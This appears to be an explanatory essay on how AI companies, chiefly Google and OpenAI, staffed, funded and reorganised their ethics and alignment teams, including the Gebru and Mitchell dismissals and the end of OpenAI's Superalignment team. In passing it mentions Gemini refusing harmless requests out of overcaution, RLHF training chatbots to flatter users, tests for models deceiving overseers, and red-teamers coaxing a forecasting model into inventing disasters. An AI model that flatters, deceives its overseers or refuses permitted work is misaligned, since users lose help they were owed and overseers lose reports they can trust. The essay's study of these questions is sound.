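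In their August 2026 review, Deng and colleagues found that studies repeatedly described responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed. Companies assigned software engineers and data scientists to core model development first, which left few to test for fairness. Studies also reported shortages of designers, user researchers and policy staff, and people in those jobs often felt insecure in them. People covered the gaps by working beyond their formal roles, which many studies identified as a cause of burnout. Some of their colleagues avoided responsible-AI work and chose projects with more resources. These problems were generally worse at startups than at large companies.

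Studies from 2024 and 2025 describe more people with dedicated responsible-AI jobs, a change from the volunteers of 2019. Some companies now also count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. But practitioners still report far fewer staff for responsible AI than for model development. The review includes the interviews by Rakova and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

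None of this shows that alignment teams took the missing posts. Rakova and colleagues asked interviewees which teams were adjacent to their work and offered product, compliance and trust-and-safety teams as examples, but not alignment teams. Ali and colleagues don't discuss alignment teams either. Deng and colleagues included "alignment" among their search terms, but their findings concern responsible-AI work, and they say researchers still need to study places such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. There is therefore the least research on the companies where the two kinds of team are most likely to work side by side.

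Computing power matters more to alignment teams. RLHF and similar methods require repeated training runs on a large model, while a bias audit can often be done by sending thousands of test questions to a finished model, which takes much less computing power. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found a related difference in published research methods. It compared 2,182 safety papers with 4,226 ethics papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 93.8% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, against 68.5% of the ethics papers. More than a third of the safety papers analysed the insides of models, and only about 1% studied people.

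Ethics researchers use computers too, but more of their work depends on reaching the people a system affects, and extra chips don't help much with that. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts from both fields said the most direct obstacles to research with people were a lack of time, funding and good participants. One expert, whose study required very specific qualifications, had to recruit several times after fraudulent respondents turned up.

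Alignment teams compete for computing power mainly with the product group, which wants the same chips to train the next model and answer paying customers. That is why OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power to long-term safety attracted so much attention. An ethics team would lose if the company paid for the chips by cutting the ethics team's budget for audits and participants, but none of these studies documents a company doing this.

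### Time before a launch

The two kinds of team need time at different stages of development. Ethics staff can do the most good early, while designers can still change what a product does or drop the AI feature altogether. Researchers testing for deception or dangerous capabilities need a model close to the one the company will release, so they have to do much of their work late. In principle, a company could schedule separate weeks for each team.

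Ali and colleagues found that product teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained the model. By then, a serious finding could delay the launch, and company leaders had often chosen the launch date with investors in mind. An interviewee with a background in philosophy thought much of the resulting anger was avoidable, and asked why teams were coming to ethics review "so late in the game".

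Alignment researchers can sometimes bring a product manager better news than ethics teams can. If a chatbot ignores half of what users ask for, for example, researchers can use RLHF to make it follow instructions more reliably. They can also report how often people prefer the new version, a number product managers already understand. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, credit applied alignment research with helping to make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent.

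An ethics reviewer is more likely to have a list of faults but no agreed standard for passing. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues recommended fairness tests to engineers, who asked him whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%. Often neither law nor research gave an answer. Another interviewee had been an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, where his team had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. Many of the people who spoke to Rakova and colleagues said their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue, and some had to describe their results in clicks or new users.

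Ethics work often improves a product, though a manager may see alignment as improvement and ethics as delay. The worst gender classifier in *Gender Shades* misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, and fixing an error like that makes the product better. One of Ali's interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them build something better. Another often heard the fear that fairness work would make a model less accurate, but hadn't found that it did. Some of Rakova's interviewees argued that repairs cost less before a launch than after it.

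RLHF can also train a chatbot to flatter its users, which can make the product more popular but worse. A product manager who looks only at user ratings would see an improvement. Strauss and colleagues list flattery among the side effects that alignment research has overlooked.

Other alignment work does little for a product in the short term. A test of whether a model deceives its overseers, for example, will either find deception or find nothing. This kind of research is also a small part of the published field. *Whose Safety?* counted 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk combined, or 1.3% of the safety total, compared with 18.2% on methods for training aligned models.

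Managers can resent safety testing as much as an ethics review. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming (deliberately provoking a system into failing) or worked closely with those who did. The testing usually began after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious flaw could force them to rebuild it.

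One team tested an AI weather-forecasting system and got it to produce invented disasters. The company's leaders liked these at first and considered using them for publicity. Then the testers found a way into the underlying system that the defending engineers couldn't close, and the leaders ordered the testers to stop. On another project, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant firm in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

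These testers mostly looked for security flaws, false information and offensive content, and many had less than a year's experience. Their accounts show that safety testing can also look like a delay, but they are weaker evidence about alignment teams at the leading American companies.

### Permission to publish

Ethics and alignment researchers both sometimes want to publish findings that embarrass their employer. An ethics researcher may have found that the company's chatbot gives women worse career advice, and an alignment researcher may have found that its newest model gave deceptive answers in a test. Approving one paper doesn't use up a quota, so the two teams mostly gain or lose permission to publish together. Product groups would rather withhold anything that helps a competitor, and lawyers would rather withhold anything that helps a plaintiff. An alignment method is probably more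 useful to a competitor, and a bias audit is probably more useful to a plaintiff, so a company could still treat the two teams' papers differently.

Some work is never proposed, so nobody has to refuse it. One person interviewed by Rakova and colleagues explained that a problem specific to one product may not interest journal editors, and that privacy rules can prevent researchers from publishing results based on customers' data. Researchers who need publications therefore have a reason to study something else.

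Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, a public database of research, which they searched for terms such as "language model". They added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

The researchers looked for papers on safety and reliability by searching titles and abstracts for words including "safety", "bias" and "alignment", then had an OpenAI language model check the results. The model sorted the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories. The researchers split the credit for joint work, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for the company.

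Counted this way, safety and reliability made up about 17% of the companies' papers (255 of 1,527) and 12% of the universities' (438 of 3,578). The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and their attention to bias had declined. The paper's opening summary says that only academics now study ethics and bias, a stronger claim than its later statement that such work is far more prominent at universities.

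Companies and universities both published little research on problems that appear after release. A separate keyword search for papers on medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, false answers, copyright and similar subjects found 67 company papers (4% of the company total) and 217 university papers (6% of the university total). Only six of the company papers dealt with behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none examined addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

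Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk in which the model itself is the source of danger. Either cause could explain the counts. The counts aren't broken down by team, so they can't show whether an alignment team took a job from a bias team. Google's figures also combine its own researchers with DeepMind's.

Publication counts also miss most of what an ethics team does for a product, because repairing a dataset or cancelling a feature rarely leads to a paper. Deng and colleagues found that fairness testing inside companies became more routine after 2023, so companies may have tested for bias more while publishing about it less. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports developers issue with new models, which can contain bias tests. Their search terms also miss much of the older work on face recognition, lending and hiring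 software.

The study's categories are also a problem. "Alignment" included making a model functional and helpful, so some of those papers describe ordinary product improvement. A paper about using RLHF to reduce stereotypes could count as alignment or bias, but not both. The study also names three different OpenAI models in different places as the one that sorted the papers, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

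A company can also continue research without publishing it. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that it may have withheld research for competitive reasons. If a company withholds research on one subject more than on another, each subject's share of its published papers will not match that subject's share of its research.

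### An invented launch with 21 days for testing

Suppose a company plans to launch a chatbot in five languages, for adults and teenagers. The company has ten testers and 21 days, or 210 person-days, to test it.

Three groups ask to test the company's chatbot. The bias testers want to check whether it gives worse answers to some groups of users. The wellbeing testers want to see how it handles long conversations with people who are distressed or becoming dependent on it. The third group wants to run dangerous-capability evaluations, which come from the same concern about catastrophic risk as alignment work but aren't strictly part of that work.

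| Person-days requested | Bias | Wellbeing | Dangerous capabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building tools to run tests and store answers | 24 | 18 | 30 | 72 |
| Finding and briefing participants or outside experts | 20 | 18 | 15 | 53 |
| Running tests and judging answers | 68 | 36 | 80 | 184 |
| Total | 112 | 72 | 125 | 309 |

The bias group asked for four people for 28 days, the wellbeing group for three people for 24 days, and the dangerous-capability group for five people for 25 days. Together they want 12 testers, but the company has 10, and no group would finish in 21 days even with all the staff it requested.

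Some of the work overlaps. All three groups need a way to send prompts to the same version of the chatbot and record its answers. Building one shared set of tools would take 36 person-days and save another 36. The bias and wellbeing groups both need participants of different ages who speak different languages, and recruiting them together could cut that work from 38 person-days to 24. The third group would still have to find its own weapons and security experts. Sharing would bring the total down to 259 person-days, which is still 49 too many.

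Most of the remaining work requires specialist judgement. A biologist who can tell whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen can't easily take over from a psychologist reading conversations with lonely teenagers. If the ten testers do everything and split the work evenly, they need 26 days. The product manager then has to accept a five-day delay or cut something.

Suppose the bias tests take ten person-days per language and the wellbeing tests with teenagers take nine. Dropping four languages and the teenage tests would save the missing 49 person-days. If the company then launches to everyone, the users it didn't test for bear the risk. It could protect them by launching only to adults in the one language it tested, but the product group would give up some customers for a while.

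In both cases the dangerous-capability evaluations are kept in full, possibly because company rules require them before a release but treat the other tests as advisory. The bias and wellbeing groups would then lose 49 person-days because of their weaker mandate, even if nobody in the third group had argued against them.

One group's findings can also disrupt the other's work. Suppose that on day 15 the bias testers discover that the chatbot gives worse medical advice to speakers of one dialect, and engineers retrain it. The dangerous-capability results now apply to an old version, so that group has to repeat at least some of its tests with six days left. Agreeing in advance on a short set of repeat tests would limit the disruption. Giving the bias testers an early version of the chatbot months before would help more, because engineers could then retrain it without disrupting the other group's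 tests.

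## What happened to ethics and alignment work at Google?

The first big public fight over ethics and alignment work at Google was between an ethics team and its own managers, who disagreed about permission to publish. No alignment team took part.

### The Ethical AI team

Gebru and Mitchell led the Ethical AI team in Google's research division. The team worked on making models more transparent, studied how AI systems treat race, and published a method for finding a model's risks during development.

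In 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and several Google colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with two linguists at the University of Washington. The title refers to their description of a language model as a system that strings together likely words without understanding them. They argued that training ever larger models uses a lot of energy, and that the people who suffer most from climate change seldom benefit from the models. They also argued that developers were collecting more text from the internet than anyone could check, so the models absorbed racist and sexist language that nobody had documented. They warned that readers might trust fluent answers that had no understanding behind them. Google already used a large language model, BERT, in its search engine, so the subject was commercially sensitive.

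Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI division, told staff that the authors had sought internal approval a day before a deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He said the paper also ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues of Gebru replied that researchers often gave a day's notice, and that reviewers normally looked for confidential information and didn't judge how well a paper covered earlier work.

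Dean's criticism may have been fair, but it doesn't explain why Google wanted its employees' names removed. Authors can fix a missing reference by adding a paragraph, and conference reviewers would usually ask them to. Removing the names would have ended Google's visible connection with the paper without filling any of its gaps.

Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and why they objected. She wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google wouldn't tell her. She also sent an angry message to an internal mailing list, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they changed nothing. On December 2, 2020, her managers cited that message and told her they accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest.

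Mitchell then used software to search her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. It said a review had found several violations of its code of conduct, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network. Google gave different reasons for the two departures, and neither was the content of the team's research. Critics saw both as retaliation.

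A day before Mitchell's dismissal, news broke that Google was putting the Ethical AI team and several other fairness teams under Marian Croak, a senior engineering executive. According to Fortune (2021), Croak would report to Dean, so the executive at the centre of the dispute kept authority over the team. In a company video, Croak described the field as polarised and said she hoped for more diplomatic conversations. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" she asked. The argument over COMPAS shows that this was a reasonable question, but the staff were complaining about who could stop them from publishing. Dean announced new policies that week and apologised to employees for how Google had handled Gebru's exit.

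In May 2021, Croak said Google planned to double its responsible-AI research staff to 200. Yet several people closely associated with the original team left, including Samy Bengio, Gebru's former manager, and Alex Hanna, who joined Gebru's new institute, DAIR. Doubling the staff would make it hard to argue that Google was abandoning the subject, but the company could add researchers without giving them more freedom to publish criticism of its main products.

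### How some alignment researchers read the departures

A Google employee interested in alignment wrote about the departures on the day Mitchell was dismissed. The employee did not think much of the cause for which Gebru had lost her job. They saw AI's energy use as a low ethical priority, since society could weigh it against AI's benefits or offset it by capturing carbon. They valued the Ethical AI team's research about as much as most everyday work at Google.

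The employee was still alarmed. Making a powerful system safe would probably make it worse by some measure that a middle manager cared about, and somebody would need enough authority to overrule that manager. The employee had hoped that official channels such as the Ethical AI team would become part of how Google built things, so that the company would have a way to adopt a method for aligning advanced systems once researchers found one. Google had now removed both of the team's leaders and had not backed down during about three months of bad press. If it would do that over a paper about energy use and bias, there was little reason to expect it to make serious sacrifices when alignment researchers asked for them.

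This argument treats ethics teams as a test case for alignment teams. It depends on both teams eventually asking a product manager to give something up, even if they disagree about which harms matter. Its weak point is assuming that Google would treat the two requests alike. An executive might dismiss a warning about bias but act on one about a model escaping control, perhaps because loss of control threatens the executive too.

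Other people interested in alignment were less persuaded. One replied that an ethics panel would be irrelevant, because a team that knew it was building a world-changing system would work in secret, and a team that didn't know wouldn't ask for the right help. A Microsoft employee thought the two fields had nearly opposite worries, since companies feared that AI would make mistakes while alignment researchers feared that it would be too good at pursuing the wrong goal. The Google employee answered that many mistakes are alignment failures, and that both fields suffered from not noticing this. Another participant suggested that the skills needed to stop a credit-scoring system from being racist should be among those needed to stop a superintelligent system from destroying everything of value.

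Several participants wanted to avoid the subject. They saw the firings as part of a political fight, mixed up with office politics, and said that discussing them would provoke people for no benefit. Others worried about the precedent or doubted that ethics teams would ever have mattered. Nobody welcomed the dismissals as a victory for alignment. This was one conversation among a few people, so it can't show what alignment researchers generally thought.

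### DeepMind and the 2023 merger

Google's best-known alignment researchers worked at DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Its technical safety researchers studied problems such as reward hacking. In 2017 the laboratory also set up a unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, to study AI's effects on people and institutions. Its outside advisers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and James Manyika, who later took charge of responsible AI at Google Research. Members of DeepMind's ethics and safety groups sometimes wrote papers together.

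For several years, Google had ethics researchers in California who worked close to its products and others in London who worked beside alignment researchers. DeepMind's leaders also sought more legal independence from their parent company, but the talks failed in 2021.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the research group to which Gebru and Mitchell had belonged, to form Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who ran the combined laboratory, presented the merger as a way to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly" (Google DeepMind, 2023). In a message to staff, Hassabis also stressed speed, better execution and simpler decision-making (Google DeepMind, 2023). OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and Google was trying to catch up.

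The merger separated the two kinds of work more than before. DeepMind's alignment researchers were now inside the organisation that would build Google's most advanced models, so they could share a boss with the people training them. Croak's Responsible AI group stayed in Google Research under Manyika, along with privacy, quantum computing, health and climate (Fortune, 2023). Nothing in the announcement suggested that either group had asked for this arrangement. DeepMind also kept some responsibility staff of its own, so the work was never neatly divided between alignment in London and ethics in California.

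### The Responsible Innovation team

Google had another ethics team, and this one reviewed products. The company created the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with Google's software. The team looked after the AI principles that Google issued in response, which included a promise not to build weapons. (Google dropped that promise in February 2025.)

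Product groups could submit projects to the team, which gave advice and sometimes told them to stop. According to Dave's (2024) Wired article, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, the team blocked image generators and voice-synthesis software that people could have used to make deepfakes. Its review of Bard, Google's first chatbot, led Google to limit how often Bard used personal pronouns, hoping that users would be less likely to treat it as a person.

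The team had about 30 members and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, or about 17 per member, which is a heavy load if each review requires someone to understand a new product. Reviews were voluntary for most product groups, so a manager who expected a difficult answer could often skip the review. Privacy reviews, by contrast, were mandatory for every project.

The team's reviewers could describe Bard's risks but could not stop its launch. In March 2023, two of them recommended against releasing the chatbot because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements, but Google released it that month. The reviewers later told The New York Times that Jen Gennai, the team's founder and director, had removed their recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether Bard should launch, because Google was releasing it as an experiment.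 She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks they had missed.

In 2022, Google moved the team into a compliance unit within Global Affairs, the division responsible for lobbying and public policy. Google said the change would centralise oversight of all its main products. Some members feared they would spend more time protecting Google and less protecting its users.

In January 2024 Gennai gave up the director's job, and the team's leading specialist on the AI principles left for Salesforce. Google split the remaining staff, moving about 90% to trust and safety and leaving 10% where they were. Sources told Dave that nobody seemed to have lost a job, but some hadn't heard how reviews would now work. They worried that Google was becoming hasty to compete in generative AI.

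A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said the move put the team at the centre of work that was already part of product reviews. He declined to say how reviews under the AI principles would continue. The company's case has some merit, since a voluntary review by 30 people can miss a great deal, and trust-and-safety staff already took part in product planning. But if specialists split their time between fake accounts and new models, the same number of employees may do much less ethics work, and you couldn't tell from head counts alone.

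### A new alignment organisation and the Gemini pictures

A few weeks later, in February 2024, DeepMind created an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment. It combined an existing group, Scalable Alignment, with a new team for the safety of artificial general intelligence. Anca Dragan, who had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo and ran a safety laboratory at Berkeley, led it.

The available reporting doesn't support the idea that Google broke up an ethics team in January and spent the savings on alignment in February. Dave's article described people moving between two units of Global Affairs, not from Global Affairs to DeepMind, and mentioned no layoffs that would have freed money for Dragan's group. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms Like Bias*, a summary of the February announcement, doesn't mention the Responsible Innovation team. Neither account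 links the two changes. Google could still have decided both in a single budget round, but the only evidence for that is the dates.

The new organisation's work also makes the swap less plausible, because its concerns included present harms, such as bad medical advice and the amplification of bias, as well as advanced AI.

In the same month, Google's handling of bias became an international embarrassment. Gemini, the chatbot that had replaced Bard, produced what the South China Morning Post's *Google consolidates teams with aim to create AI products faster* called "ahistorical images of people". When users asked for German soldiers of the Second World War, for example, some of the pictures showed Black and Asian people in uniform. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix, and Pichai told employees that the results were unacceptable.

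Image generators learn from pictures on the internet, so they tend to draw a white man when a user asks for a doctor or a chief executive. Google had tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people to counter this. The company later explained that the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests because it misclassified them as sensitive.

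The failure gave critics of AI ethics an easy example, and it lends some support to the scoping argument. "Show a range of people" is too broad to build into a product. A better instruction would be to vary people's appearance when the request leaves it open, as with "a doctor", and to follow the historical evidence when the request names a particular time and place. But that rule is easy to write and to test with a few dozen historical prompts.

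Mitchell, who had moved to the AI company Hugging Face, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the critics'. She argued in Time magazine that the failure came from too little ethics expertise. Ethics specialists begin by listing a product's foreseeable uses, she said, and someone who did that would have thought of historical pictures. Her explanation fits the failure well, although she was not a neutral judge of Google. An alignment researcher could describe the same failure as rewarding the model for variety without specifying when variety was unwanted, much as the designer of the imaginary cleaning robot rewarded it for seeing no mess.

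The break-up of the Responsible Innovation team probably doesn't explain what went wrong. Google had already given ethical review of its most advanced models, including Gemini, to DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, as Dave noted in January. It is less clear who reviewed the chatbot's image feature, which is separate from the underlying model. A reviewer can approve a model that works well on its own without ever seeing the instructions a product team later adds.

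In April 2024, Google reorganised again, moving the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. This put responsible-AI and alignment researchers in the same organisation, a year after the merger had left responsible AI outside DeepMind. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to a central trust-and-safety group, which would receive more money for testing. The South China Morning Post reported that Google also presented the changes as a way to focus on launching AI tools.

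### The move to Global Affairs

This arrangement lasted a little over two years. By the summer of 2026, DeepMind was months late with Gemini 3.5 Pro and had lost several leading researchers to competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), which also described resignations over an April deal with the Pentagon. On August 5, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis was becoming chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and handing daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer. Dean, whose dispute with Gebru had begun almost six years earlier, was leaving to start a company.

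Later that month, Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility unit, about 90 people, into Global Affairs. Woo had seen the internal email announcing the decision. Some members of the unit asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers refused, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), Shopifreaks' summary of Woo's report.

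Most of the staff's objections were about independence and access. Staff told managers that they would see less of what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported fears that the unit would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* described similar worries.

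Access matters because much of what a tester needs to know never appears in a formal document. Suppose engineers decide in May to let a chatbot remember months of conversation with each user. A psychologist who works with them may hear about it that week and start planning a study of emotional dependence. If the psychologist's unit had the same staff and formal duties but sat in another division, the psychologist might not learn of the feature until the launch review in August, when there may be too little time to finish the study.

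The concern about independence arises because Global Affairs also lobbies governments for rules that suit Google. If a test showed that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the finding might be awkward for colleagues telling legislators that existing safeguards were adequate. Members of the Responsible Innovation team had much the same worry in 2022.

DeepMind wasn't a neutral place for the unit either, because its leaders had a late model to deliver and competitors to catch, and so had their own reasons to dislike bad results. A reviewer who reports to someone outside the laboratory may find it easier to recommend a delay. For this reason, banks and drug companies often separate the people who check a product from the people who make it. This works only if the checkers have guaranteed access to the product and someone senior will act on what they find. The staff complained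 partly that they would lose that access.

Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them influence safety across its models and products. In 2024, it had moved Responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the models, and staff gave a very similar reason for staying where they were in 2026. Both kinds of closeness are useful, and a company can reasonably change its mind about which it needs more, but Google didn't address the conflict in its public explanation.

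Helen King, who led responsibility work at DeepMind, assured the staff that their remit, computing power and number of posts would stay the same. This was a substantial promise, because many ethics teams have lost people or budgets in reorganisations, and testers can't do much without computing power. But it did not cover what the staff feared most. Even with all 90 posts, the team could see models later than before or have to send its findings to an executive with different priorities.

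The unit that Google moved out of DeepMind studies how chatbots affect the people who use them, and also runs dangerous-capability evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because Google moved both kinds of work together, it would be a mistake to describe the transfer as the removal of an ethics team while the alignment team kept the better position. Even with its weapons testing, the unit was no more successful in resisting the transfer than one would expect if it tested only for bias.

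The alignment researchers appear to have stayed in DeepMind. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a directory entry from before the transfer, lists groups there working on interpretability (understanding what a model computes internally), scalable oversight, and loss of control. None of the reports on the transfer lists these groups among those that moved, and Woo mentions research groups that stayed. The directory also lists a frontier-safety group that works on evaluations and threat models. Its subject overlaps with the weapons testing that moved to Global Affairs, and Google hasn't publicly explained how the two divisions share that work.

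The refused requests show that some responsibility staff would have preferred a place in the remaining research groups, but not that alignment researchers wanted to keep them out or had argued for the transfer. Managers may have refused because letting people choose would have emptied the unit, or because those groups had no vacancies.

FutureSearch's forecast *What will be Google DeepMind's organizational structural state on December 31, 2027* (2026) says the transfer was complete by early September and gives an 80% chance that DeepMind will still be a distinct unit under a senior vice-president at the end of 2027. FutureSearch treats the transfer as one sign that Google is drawing DeepMind further into its corporate structure. DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute on September 16 and has since released several Gemini 4 models. Those releases were the first real test of the new arrangement,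 but no published account compares the unit's access to these models with its access to earlier ones.

Such an account may be slow to appear. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, summarised a Washington Post report from November about contracts at DeepMind's London office. Many employees there had to sign agreements not to disparage the company to get the job. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some criticised it openly. One thought it was meant to intimidate people even if Google could never enforce it. Employees bound by such a clause would take a risk by saying publicly that the transfer has weakened testing, so the lack of public complaints since September is poor evidence that the staff's fears were wrong.

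## Why did OpenAI break up its long-term safety teams?

Google's public troubles began with an ethics team, but the best-known teams that OpenAI closed worked on catastrophic risk. In 2023 OpenAI's alignment team had a famous leader, a four-year goal and a public promise of computing power. By early 2026 the company had closed it and two other teams concerned with the long term, though parts of the work continued elsewhere in the company.

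### Three teams in 2023

OpenAI had employed long-term safety researchers since its founding, and some had left to start Anthropic. By the end of 2023, OpenAI had divided its safety work among three teams according to how far ahead each one looked. Safety Systems dealt with current models such as ChatGPT. Preparedness looked for severe risks in upcoming models. Superalignment worked on controlling superintelligence, which didn't exist yet.

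In medicine, for example, Safety Systems would try to stop ChatGPT from giving a patient dangerous advice. Preparedness would test whether the next model could help someone make a pathogen. Superalignment would ask how people could supervise a model whose biological research was too advanced for any biologist to check. Only Superalignment was purely an alignment team. Safety Systems was broader than a typical responsible-AI team because it handled deliberate misuse as well as biased or harmful answers.

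In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, one of the inventors of RLHF. OpenAI described the team as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias, discrimination and overreliance, so its stated plan did not cut ethics work.

The Preparedness team received its rules that December. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, describes a process that could limit a model's release or development according to its measured risk. The framework also created a Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company. In the later version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Safety specialists could therefore formally argue for delay, but executives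 could overrule them.

Superalignment published its main experiment in the same month. The researchers wanted to know what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises, as people would be with a superintelligent system. They had a weak model label a set of training questions, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. Then they calculated how much of the strong model's advantage survived:

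share recovered = (strong model taught by weak model − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 90% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 80% after training on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered 20 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, or two-thirds. In the real experiment, GPT-4 learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The approach worked less well for reward models, which RLHF depends on. Following up on such a result takes many training runs on a company's best models, so the team needed a lot of chips.

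### The promise of 20%

In the July 2023 announcement, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to Superalignment's research, spread over four years. Journalists and critics often shortened this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which is a much bigger promise because it would include computing power secured later. If OpenAI's supply later grew eightfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the new total.

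The wording also set no schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, quoted someone familiar with the team who said that nobody had ever told it how to calculate the 20%. That person mentioned several possible readings. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The readings would then give the team roughly these amounts:

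| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Very little until the last year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |

The most generous reading is worth four times as much as the others, and the last would let the company put off most of the cost until 2026 or 2027.

About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One person said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious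 ideas.

These sources were anonymous, and researchers at any AI company will say they need more chips. But Leike complained publicly of "struggling for compute", and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. There is good evidence that the team got far less than the announcement had led people to expect. It is harder to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, because on the last reading it still had three years to provide the compute, though closing the team weakened that defence.

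In August 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the pledge as 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. The original announcement was narrower and concerned superintelligence. Under Altman's description, the computing power used to teach ChatGPT to refuse abusive requests could also count. An ethics team might have welcomed the change, but it also made it easier for OpenAI to meet the pledge without doing anything new.

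### The end of Superalignment

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company.

OpenAI's stated reason was that it wanted to tie Superalignment's work more closely to its research teams. Axios reported that this change had begun weeks earlier. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theorizing about future models to testing models already in development. Brockman also said the company was willing to delay a release over safety.

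A reasonable argument for working this way is that alignment researchers who sit with the people training a model can try ideas on it sooner. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to the change but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

Leike gave a different explanation. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. His complaint went beyond access to chips. According to Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, he said the team was meant to be a check on the researchers building OpenAI's models but had too little say over the company's work. Integrating a safety team makes it harder for the team to act as a check, as Google's reviewers feared when their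 own teams moved.

Office politics mattered too. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work at the office. Kahn's sources said that without Sutskever, the team had no one with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Five of them said the shortage then got worse, while another said it had been bad from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, since Sutskever may have reduced the shortage without ending it.

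In the Lawfare commentary *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) treated the resignations as evidence. He argued that OpenAI was probably the best place in the world to work on alignment, so people who believed in the danger would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned the work. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Leike soon joined Anthropic, which was also building advanced models and employed alignment researchers. His move shows that he thought he could do better work there, which could be true even if OpenAI was still doing alignment work.

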